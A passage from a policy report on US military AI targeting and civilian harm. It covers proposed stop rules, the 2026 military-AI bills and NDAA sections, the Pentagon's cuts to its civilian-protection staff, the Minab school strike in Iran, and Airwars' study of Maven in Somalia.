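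Two proposals concern what happens after civilians die. *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* would have Congress require the Pentagon to disclose when targeting algorithms played a part in civilian harm, and which ones, even if they only supported a decision. Brian Hudson goes further in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). He borrows from software engineering the practice that a team exceeding an agreed level of failure stops releasing new features until it has fixed the problem. Under his rule, credible evidence of grave civilian harm would lead to a temporary suspension of the AI system in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and the approval process, and a public explanation.

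Hudson's rule is the only one of these proposals that would make a command stop using a tool. That makes it strong but hard to apply. By Hudson's account, Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, so suspending the whole platform could halt a campaign. Suspending one function, such as its ranking of buildings, would be more realistic. The rule would also give commanders a reason to avoid finding that harm occurred, even though under the instruction such a finding doesn't imply wrongdoing. An independent body would probably have to decide when the rule applied.

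### The 2026 bills

Most of these ideas need a decision by the Pentagon or an act of Congress. In May and June 2026, senators introduced several bills on military AI, and parts of them entered the Senate's version of the NDAA for fiscal year 2027. Wilbanks and Chappell compared them section by section. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), published in the Arms Control Association's magazine, describes the Senate committee's text. The table shows how the main texts treat three subjects.

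| Text | AI that suggests targets | Records and incidents | Civilian harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillibrand bill | Needs a senior official's approval before use | Logs that can support investigations; reports on security incidents and worrying model behaviour | Not named among reportable incidents |
| Schiff bill | Mostly concerns autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Repositories of incidents and system failures | Tests with a realistic civilian presence |
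| Kelly bill | Emphasises human control over the use of force | Records of targeting decisions | Puts a Pentagon civilian harm office into statute, with no link to AI |
| Senate NDAA | Covers AI used in targeting (section 1647) | Records of target-selection data and logic; repository of failures and near misses | Reviews consider the risk to "nontargets" |
| House NDAA | Extends Directive 3000.09 to decision support (section 1524) | Programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities (section 1502) | Leaves risk mitigation measures to the Pentagon |

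Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, classes target recommendation for lethal operations as a "high-consequence" use of AI. An official at least as senior as an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to confirm in writing that the Pentagon had tested the system realistically, completed a legal review and documented how it can fail. The system would need logs good enough for an investigation. The person accountable for its use would need to be able to pause it in practice and, where technically feasible, see the information behind its recommendations. An officer with only 20 seconds and a name on a screen would struggle to meet that standard, although the bill sets no minimum review time.

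The bill's incident reports are much less useful for protecting civilians. The definition of an incident covers theft of a model, sabotage of its data, security flaws and dangerous behaviour that the contractor had not disclosed. If software working normally on old data labelled a school as a barracks, the case would not clearly qualify, though the Secretary of Defense could add it under a general clause about national security and the department's operations.

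Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill mainly prohibits three things: AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons, AI surveillance of people in the United States, and lethal autonomous weapons used without appropriate human judgment. These prohibitions largely leave out decision support. The Secretary could waive the last one in extraordinary circumstances if the weapon's error rate was no higher than that of trained human operators. That condition doesn't account for the number of targets. If people and software are both wrong 5% of the time, 100 targets include five mistakes and 1,000 targets include 50. Wilbanks and Chappell make the related criticism that none of the bills deals with the pace and scale of AI-assisted campaigns.

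The Senate NDAA keeps the three prohibitions and drops the waiver. Section 1647, which draws mostly on a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, requires that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". They must be able to supervise a system, intervene or shut it down, comply with the law and understand the context in which the weapon operates. The Pentagon would sort systems into two tiers by how much human judgment they need. Section 1653 requires the Secretary to issue regulations to preserve an accountable human chain of command.

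This language suits a weapon in flight better than a list of targets. An operator can shut down a drone that has locked on to the wrong vehicle, but a shutdown switch does not help an officer who accepts a bad suggestion from a system that seems to be working properly. The Senate text's training requirement is more relevant, since staff would have to learn to question and override AI outputs. The duty to keep target-selection data and logic is also more relevant, and it would fill much of the record-keeping gap in the civilian harm rules. Liang also pointed out that the Pentagon has proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would test these systems.

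The incident repository has a similar limitation. It would collect the system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses that engineers need to repair software, but a civilian harm assessment cell needs to know which strikes used the software and who died in them. Wilbanks and Chappell found that few of the Senate bills specifically require civilian harm reporting, and that none systematically requires AI-specific harm assessments, impact assessments before deployment, or reviews after a strike. A repository could therefore record a fault in a targeting program without anyone connecting it to particular civilian deaths.

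### The rival route through Directive 3000.09

The House bill would extend the Pentagon's weapons policy, Directive 3000.09, to decision support. Section 1524, from Representative Sara Jacobs, orders an update to cover AI systems "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about force. According to Hudson, the committee's text covers operational planning, target development, the choice of weapon and recommendations to engage. The new policy would have to address human responsibility, traceable records, testing, training and human intervention. It would also have to sort systems into categories with different constraints.

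This would remove the doubt about whether the directive applies to software at a headquarters. Another advantage is that the directive already has a process for senior officials to review a system before the military develops or fields it. The civilian harm instruction has nothing comparable for targeting software. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum already orders a rewrite of the directive, but a statute could require the Pentagon to include decision support, which the memorandum does not.

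But the directive covers systems, and civilian harm often depends on how and where a command uses them. A program may pass its review and then work from an outdated map, or an officer may approve its suggestions under a rule that accepts many civilian deaths. The directive has no procedure for assessing reports of casualties or responding to victims, and section 1524, as described, would not add one. Liang noted that the House text also leaves more of the detail to the Pentagon than the Senate text does.

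The two routes could work together if the texts referred to each other. Directive 3000.09 could govern whether a targeting system enters service and what records it keeps, and the civilian harm instruction could govern its use in an operation and the review of any deaths. The revised directive would have to require commands to give those records to civilian harm assessors. Neither NDAA text is known to contain such a requirement.

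None of these provisions is certain to become law. The Senate failed to take up its bill on 14 July 2026, when a 50–46 vote fell short of the 60 needed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The House passed its own version 216–212 on 22 July, Lee reported in Time (*House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). Democrats in both chambers mainly objected to the war in Iran. House Republicans arranged to attach a disputed voting bill, which Senate Republican leaders said they lacked the votes to pass.

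As of early December 2026, it was unconfirmed whether the two chambers had agreed on a final text. The negotiators can keep, rewrite or drop any of the four AI sections. Compromise texts like this usually pass in December or January.

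## Can the rules restrain AI targeting after the cuts of 2025?

The civilian harm rules remain in force, but since early 2025 the Defense Department has lost most of the staff and tools it needs to carry them out. In early 2026 the United States went to war with Iran, using the Maven Smart System to help select targets. On the first day of the war, a US missile hit a primary school.

### The inspector general's evaluation

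The department's Inspector General began evaluating the action plan in October 2024, before the cuts, and published the results on 13 May 2026. The evaluation found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partially completed the other four, although an appendix to the report lists six as mostly completed and five as partially completed (DoD Inspector General, 2026). The department had fully completed none of them by the plan's deadline, the end of fiscal year 2025.

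The "mostly complete" rating was generous. An objective received it if more than half of its actions were at least mostly complete, and an action received it if more than half of the responsible offices had finished or were on track to finish. In principle, an objective could receive this rating with little more than a quarter of the assigned work done or on schedule.

Some of the problems predate the cuts. The steering committee did not settle which offices were responsible for each action until December 2024, and many parts of the department struggled to hire qualified people. Two early shortcomings matter for AI targeting. The Joint Staff standardised the terms for levels of certainty only in doctrine, which is advisory, and never set how certain an officer must be to identify a target, though it disputes that the plan required this. Its guidance on civilian harm assessments also lacked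 the standard list of questions the plan called for, so officials had no list to which they could add a question about AI.

In February 2025 the acting policy chief and the Secretary of the Army separately proposed closing or greatly shrinking the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The Army's proposal would also have cancelled the action plan and the instruction. In May the department asked Congress to repeal the statute that requires the Center. According to the DoD Inspector General, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but many offices acted as if he had already approved the proposals. The steering committee stopped meeting, commands reassigned their civilian harm staff, and the Army stopped paying for red-team instructors and for a new database of civilian harm. Testers had found the unfinished database unusable, but the Center was supposed to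 use it for three of its nine statutory purposes. Without it, staff will find it harder to spot a fault that recurs across many strikes.

The evaluators concluded that the department "may not comply" with the instruction, a policy that federal law requires. *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report*, a Just Security article by a staff member of the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC), goes further than the evaluators' wording by treating this as a finding that the Pentagon is violating its policy and the law.

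Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, replied in December 2025 that the department complied with both statutes and didn't need a compliance plan. He said it had designated a senior official for civilian casualties, as the first statute requires, and the Center still had full-time staff, which he believed satisfied the second. The DoD Inspector General disagreed, because the first also requires the official to develop a policy and oversee compliance with it, and the second assigns the Center specific tasks. Colby expected a review of the Center to end by 31 January 2026 and a review of department policy by 31 December. As of early December, it was unconfirmed whether either review had led to a decision on the instruction.

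The evaluation gives few figures for the staff losses. It reports that the Center lost "large numbers of personnel and leaders" and that one combatant command had given up most of its civilian harm staff by March 2025. Headcounts come from other sources and differ slightly. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, cited an unreleased Pentagon report that put the Center's staff at 40 in January 2025 and nine (seven civilians and two service members) at the end of the year. CIVIC's figure is seven, perhaps because it counts only the civilians. CIVIC estimates that the whole programme has kept about a tenth of the more than 160 people it had at the end of 2024. The team at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, went from about ten people to one. For fiscal year 2026 Congress provided $11.6 million, or 16%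 of what the department had once estimated the plan would need.

The unreleased report also describes an AI assistant that the Center was developing to speed up civilian harm assessments. Software could reasonably help sort reports of harm or search strike records for a matching time and place. Letting it influence whether a report meets the "more likely than not" standard is riskier. A few overworked assessors checking a long list of suggested answers would be in much the same position as an officer checking a long list of suggested targets, and if they wrongly dismissed a report, a family would be left without acknowledgement. The instruction contains no rule for testing such a tool or checking its answers.

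### Arguments over the cuts

Crootof (2026) notes in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that Hegseth's slogan for the department is "lethality, lethality, lethality". The argument for the cuts is that commanders should be able to act quickly, with few constraints beyond the law of war, which binds them anyway. Delay can also get Americans killed when the enemy is shooting back.

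The programme's record gives this argument some support. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the department set goals and measures for the action plan. The department refused, so it has no agreed way to show that the plan reduced civilian harm. The DoD Inspector General also noted that most combatant commands had not carried out strikes recently, so some of the new specialists may have had little to do.

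But officials on the Joint Staff and at the commands told the evaluators that the cuts endanger troops and missions as well as civilians. A strike on the wrong target wastes a munition, leaves the real enemy in place and pulls staff away to deal with the consequences. Just Security reported that military leaders, including some whom Trump appointed, have affirmed the programme's importance, and that veterans' groups have asked Hegseth to protect it. Crootof cites research on more than 2,000 incidents that attributed half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan to misidentification. It also found that special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. This is only a correlation, and better intelligence could have caused both changes, but improving intelligence about targets and the people around them was a large part of the action plan's aim. The point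 about idle commands also can't explain why Central Command has one person for this work.

### The Minab school strike

The strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. The Associated Press report *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) called it the deadliest reported strike of the war. Admiral Bradley Cooper, who leads Central Command, later told Congress that the attack matched a US strike and US munitions.

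Sources differ on the death toll. Turse reported more than 150 dead, most of them children. *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster PressTV, gave 168. Crootof, who misdated the strike to March, gave at least 175.

The most likely cause is outdated intelligence. PressTV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) relayed a July 2026 CNN report that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that information on targets in Iran was old. PressTV has an interest in a damaging account, but its source was an American broadcaster. The military opened an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but it had not released the results by July. That month, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*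 relayed another CNN report that the Pentagon had delayed a separate intelligence review. Members of Congress demanded the investigation's findings on 13 July, according to Stewart and Ali's Reuters report, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). Two defence officials told Turse that the Center's remaining staff are not allowed to investigate such incidents.

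As of July, the department had not disclosed whether AI helped select the school. If the report about the warnings is correct, the database worked as it should and people overrode it. Maven could still have contributed, for instance by passing the target along without displaying the warning, or by helping to produce so many targets that nobody had time to look into the warning. Investigators would need software records to tell these possibilities apart, and the instruction does not clearly require those records.

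The pace of the campaign makes the second possibility plausible. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help and 13,000 within a month, an average of over 400 a day. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. A military can prepare targets years before a war, so a fast first day does not prove that reviews were careless. But older target files are also more likely to be out of date about how a building is used.

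Maven's early test results are limited evidence about Minab. Maven recognised 60% of tanks in some tests. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Intercept, reports that the journalist Katrina Manson found the first models' detection accuracy was below 30% in unfamiliar terrain and sometimes below 10%. These figures are for image-recognition software from around 2017, and the system used in Iran is much newer. They also measure only how well the software detects objects. A program could recognise every building in Minab and still treat a school as a military site because an old file described it that way.

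### Crootof's argument

Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, argues that asking whether AI helped select the school is a distraction. After the strike, some people speculated that Anthropic's AI model for defence users was partly to blame, because the company had just had a public dispute with the Pentagon. Crootof points instead to earlier mistakes, including a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people and the 2021 drone strike in Kabul. In both cases, she writes, operators read ambiguous information as confirmation that they had found a legitimate target. She sees Minab as another failure of the process for choosing targets, made worse because the department had cut the people whose job was to prevent such failures. She overstates the cuts when she says the department "shuttered" its civilian harm institutions, since the Center still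 operates, though its staff of nine cannot do all the work that 40 people did.

Crootof argues that AI can repeat an old error across many more targets, and that having a person approve each target does not solve the problem. Her example is from 1988, when the combat system on the USS Vincennes labelled an Iranian airliner as a fighter jet. The crew shot it down, killing 290 people, although other data contradicted the label.

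Her argument favors working through the civilian harm rules, which already address the ordinary causes of misidentification, over writing a separate code on military AI, which might not address them. It also makes staffing a priority, because a question about AI on an assessment form will achieve little if the command has nobody to fill in the form.

She separates the tool from the procedure a little too neatly, though. Checks that work for ten targets a day may fail at 400, and nobody can design a good check without knowing what errors the software tends to make. If the fault lies in the procedure, fixing it includes testing the software and recording its suggestions.

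### Maven in Somalia

The only study of civilian harm before and after the US military introduced AI targeting covers Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published by the monitoring group Airwars on 18 November 2026, compares alleged US strikes in the two years before Maven's image-recognition software arrived at a Somali airbase in December 2017 with those in the two years after. The figures below are from Bot Mutiny's summary, except for the deaths per strike, which are calculated from those figures.

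| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from an increase in strikes. At the earlier average of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. More frequent bombing therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike for the other 19. The estimate of 19 is uncertain because only about nine strikes in the earlier period had reported civilian casualties, so one or two bad incidents could change the average a lot.

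Faster target-finding, one of Maven's aims, may explain the extra strikes, but so may looser rules. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a requirement for near certainty before a strike. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. The March change came nine months before Maven, so the "before" period mixes strikes under strict and loose rules. It would be better to compare those nine months with the nine months after Maven arrived, although the numbers would be even smaller.

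The counts are also uncertain. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warned that Airwars' 2023 data may attribute other forces' strikes to the United States. Similar errors in the earlier data would distort the comparison only if they affected one period more than the other.

With no comparison group and no public list of the strikes that used AI, the study can't show that Maven caused any of the deaths, or rule out that more people would have died without the software. It does challenge the claim that AI made these strikes safer, because no such improvement is visible in the data. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", a claim the Pentagon could test with its own records.

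One case in the study shows why accuracy alone is a poor measure of safety. During the 2019 raid targeting the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack on it. A survivor, Barakat, said that he and his two friends were farm labourers on their way home from work. The attack killed the friends and blew off his right arm. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. An ordinary accuracy test would count this detection as a success because there was a vehicle on the road, but the dispute is over who was in it.

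### Staff, speed and secrecy

Rules may have no effect if nobody has time to apply them, and Central Command's response to reports from Iran partly supports that objection. When Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked Cooper whether the command had looked into public reports of nearly 40 strikes on hospitals and schools, he said it had not. Five days later he told a House committee that he and his team had spent the weekend reviewing the reports and that only Minab matched a US strike. A weekend might be enough to check the reports against records of US operations, especially as Israel was also bombing Iran, but it is very little time to gather outside evidence. Just Security argued that Cooper's conclusion contradicted civil society reporting and that the review did not follow the department's procedures.

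Still, the rules had some effect, because the command checked the reports after a senator asked about them. The Pentagon also still makes larger admissions. In August 2026, Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) described a report to Congress in which the Pentagon accepted responsibility for those deaths, which were caused by attacks in Yemen in 2025.

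The cuts confirm Rosen's warning that policy is no substitute for law, but also show that a statute may not be enough. The law kept the Center open, but more than three-quarters of the Center's staff were still lost. For AI targeting, this favours measures that need few people once in place, such as automatic logging of the software's suggestions, over a red team, which would not survive a hiring freeze.

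Another objection is that assessments cannot keep up with strikes planned as quickly as AI allows. But the workload depends on how many strikes produce reports of harm. Suppose that 1% of the 13,000 targets in the first month led to an assessment and that each assessment took one person five working days. The assessments would take 650 working days in total, or 13 weeks for ten people and about two and a half years for one. On these assumptions, the team that Central Command had before the cuts could have coped, with some delay.

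Speed is harder to deal with before a strike, because a late answer is useless then. Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). That problem calls for the slower reviews that Rosen proposed, and more assessors would not solve it.

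Secrecy limits what anyone outside the military can learn. DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, an article on the anti-war site Antiwar.com, that Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025 and then carried out at least 104 strikes in Somalia in the first 11 months of 2026. The military can answer questions about AI when it chooses to. After a strike on 2 February 2024 killed a civilian, a spokesperson told Airwars and The Independent that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The reliability of that answer depends on the military's records, because a file with no field for AI would contain no indication of AI even if it had been used.

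Commanders can keep a classified log even though they have legitimate reasons to hide some details of their targeting software from an enemy. Assessors and congressional staff with security clearances could read it.
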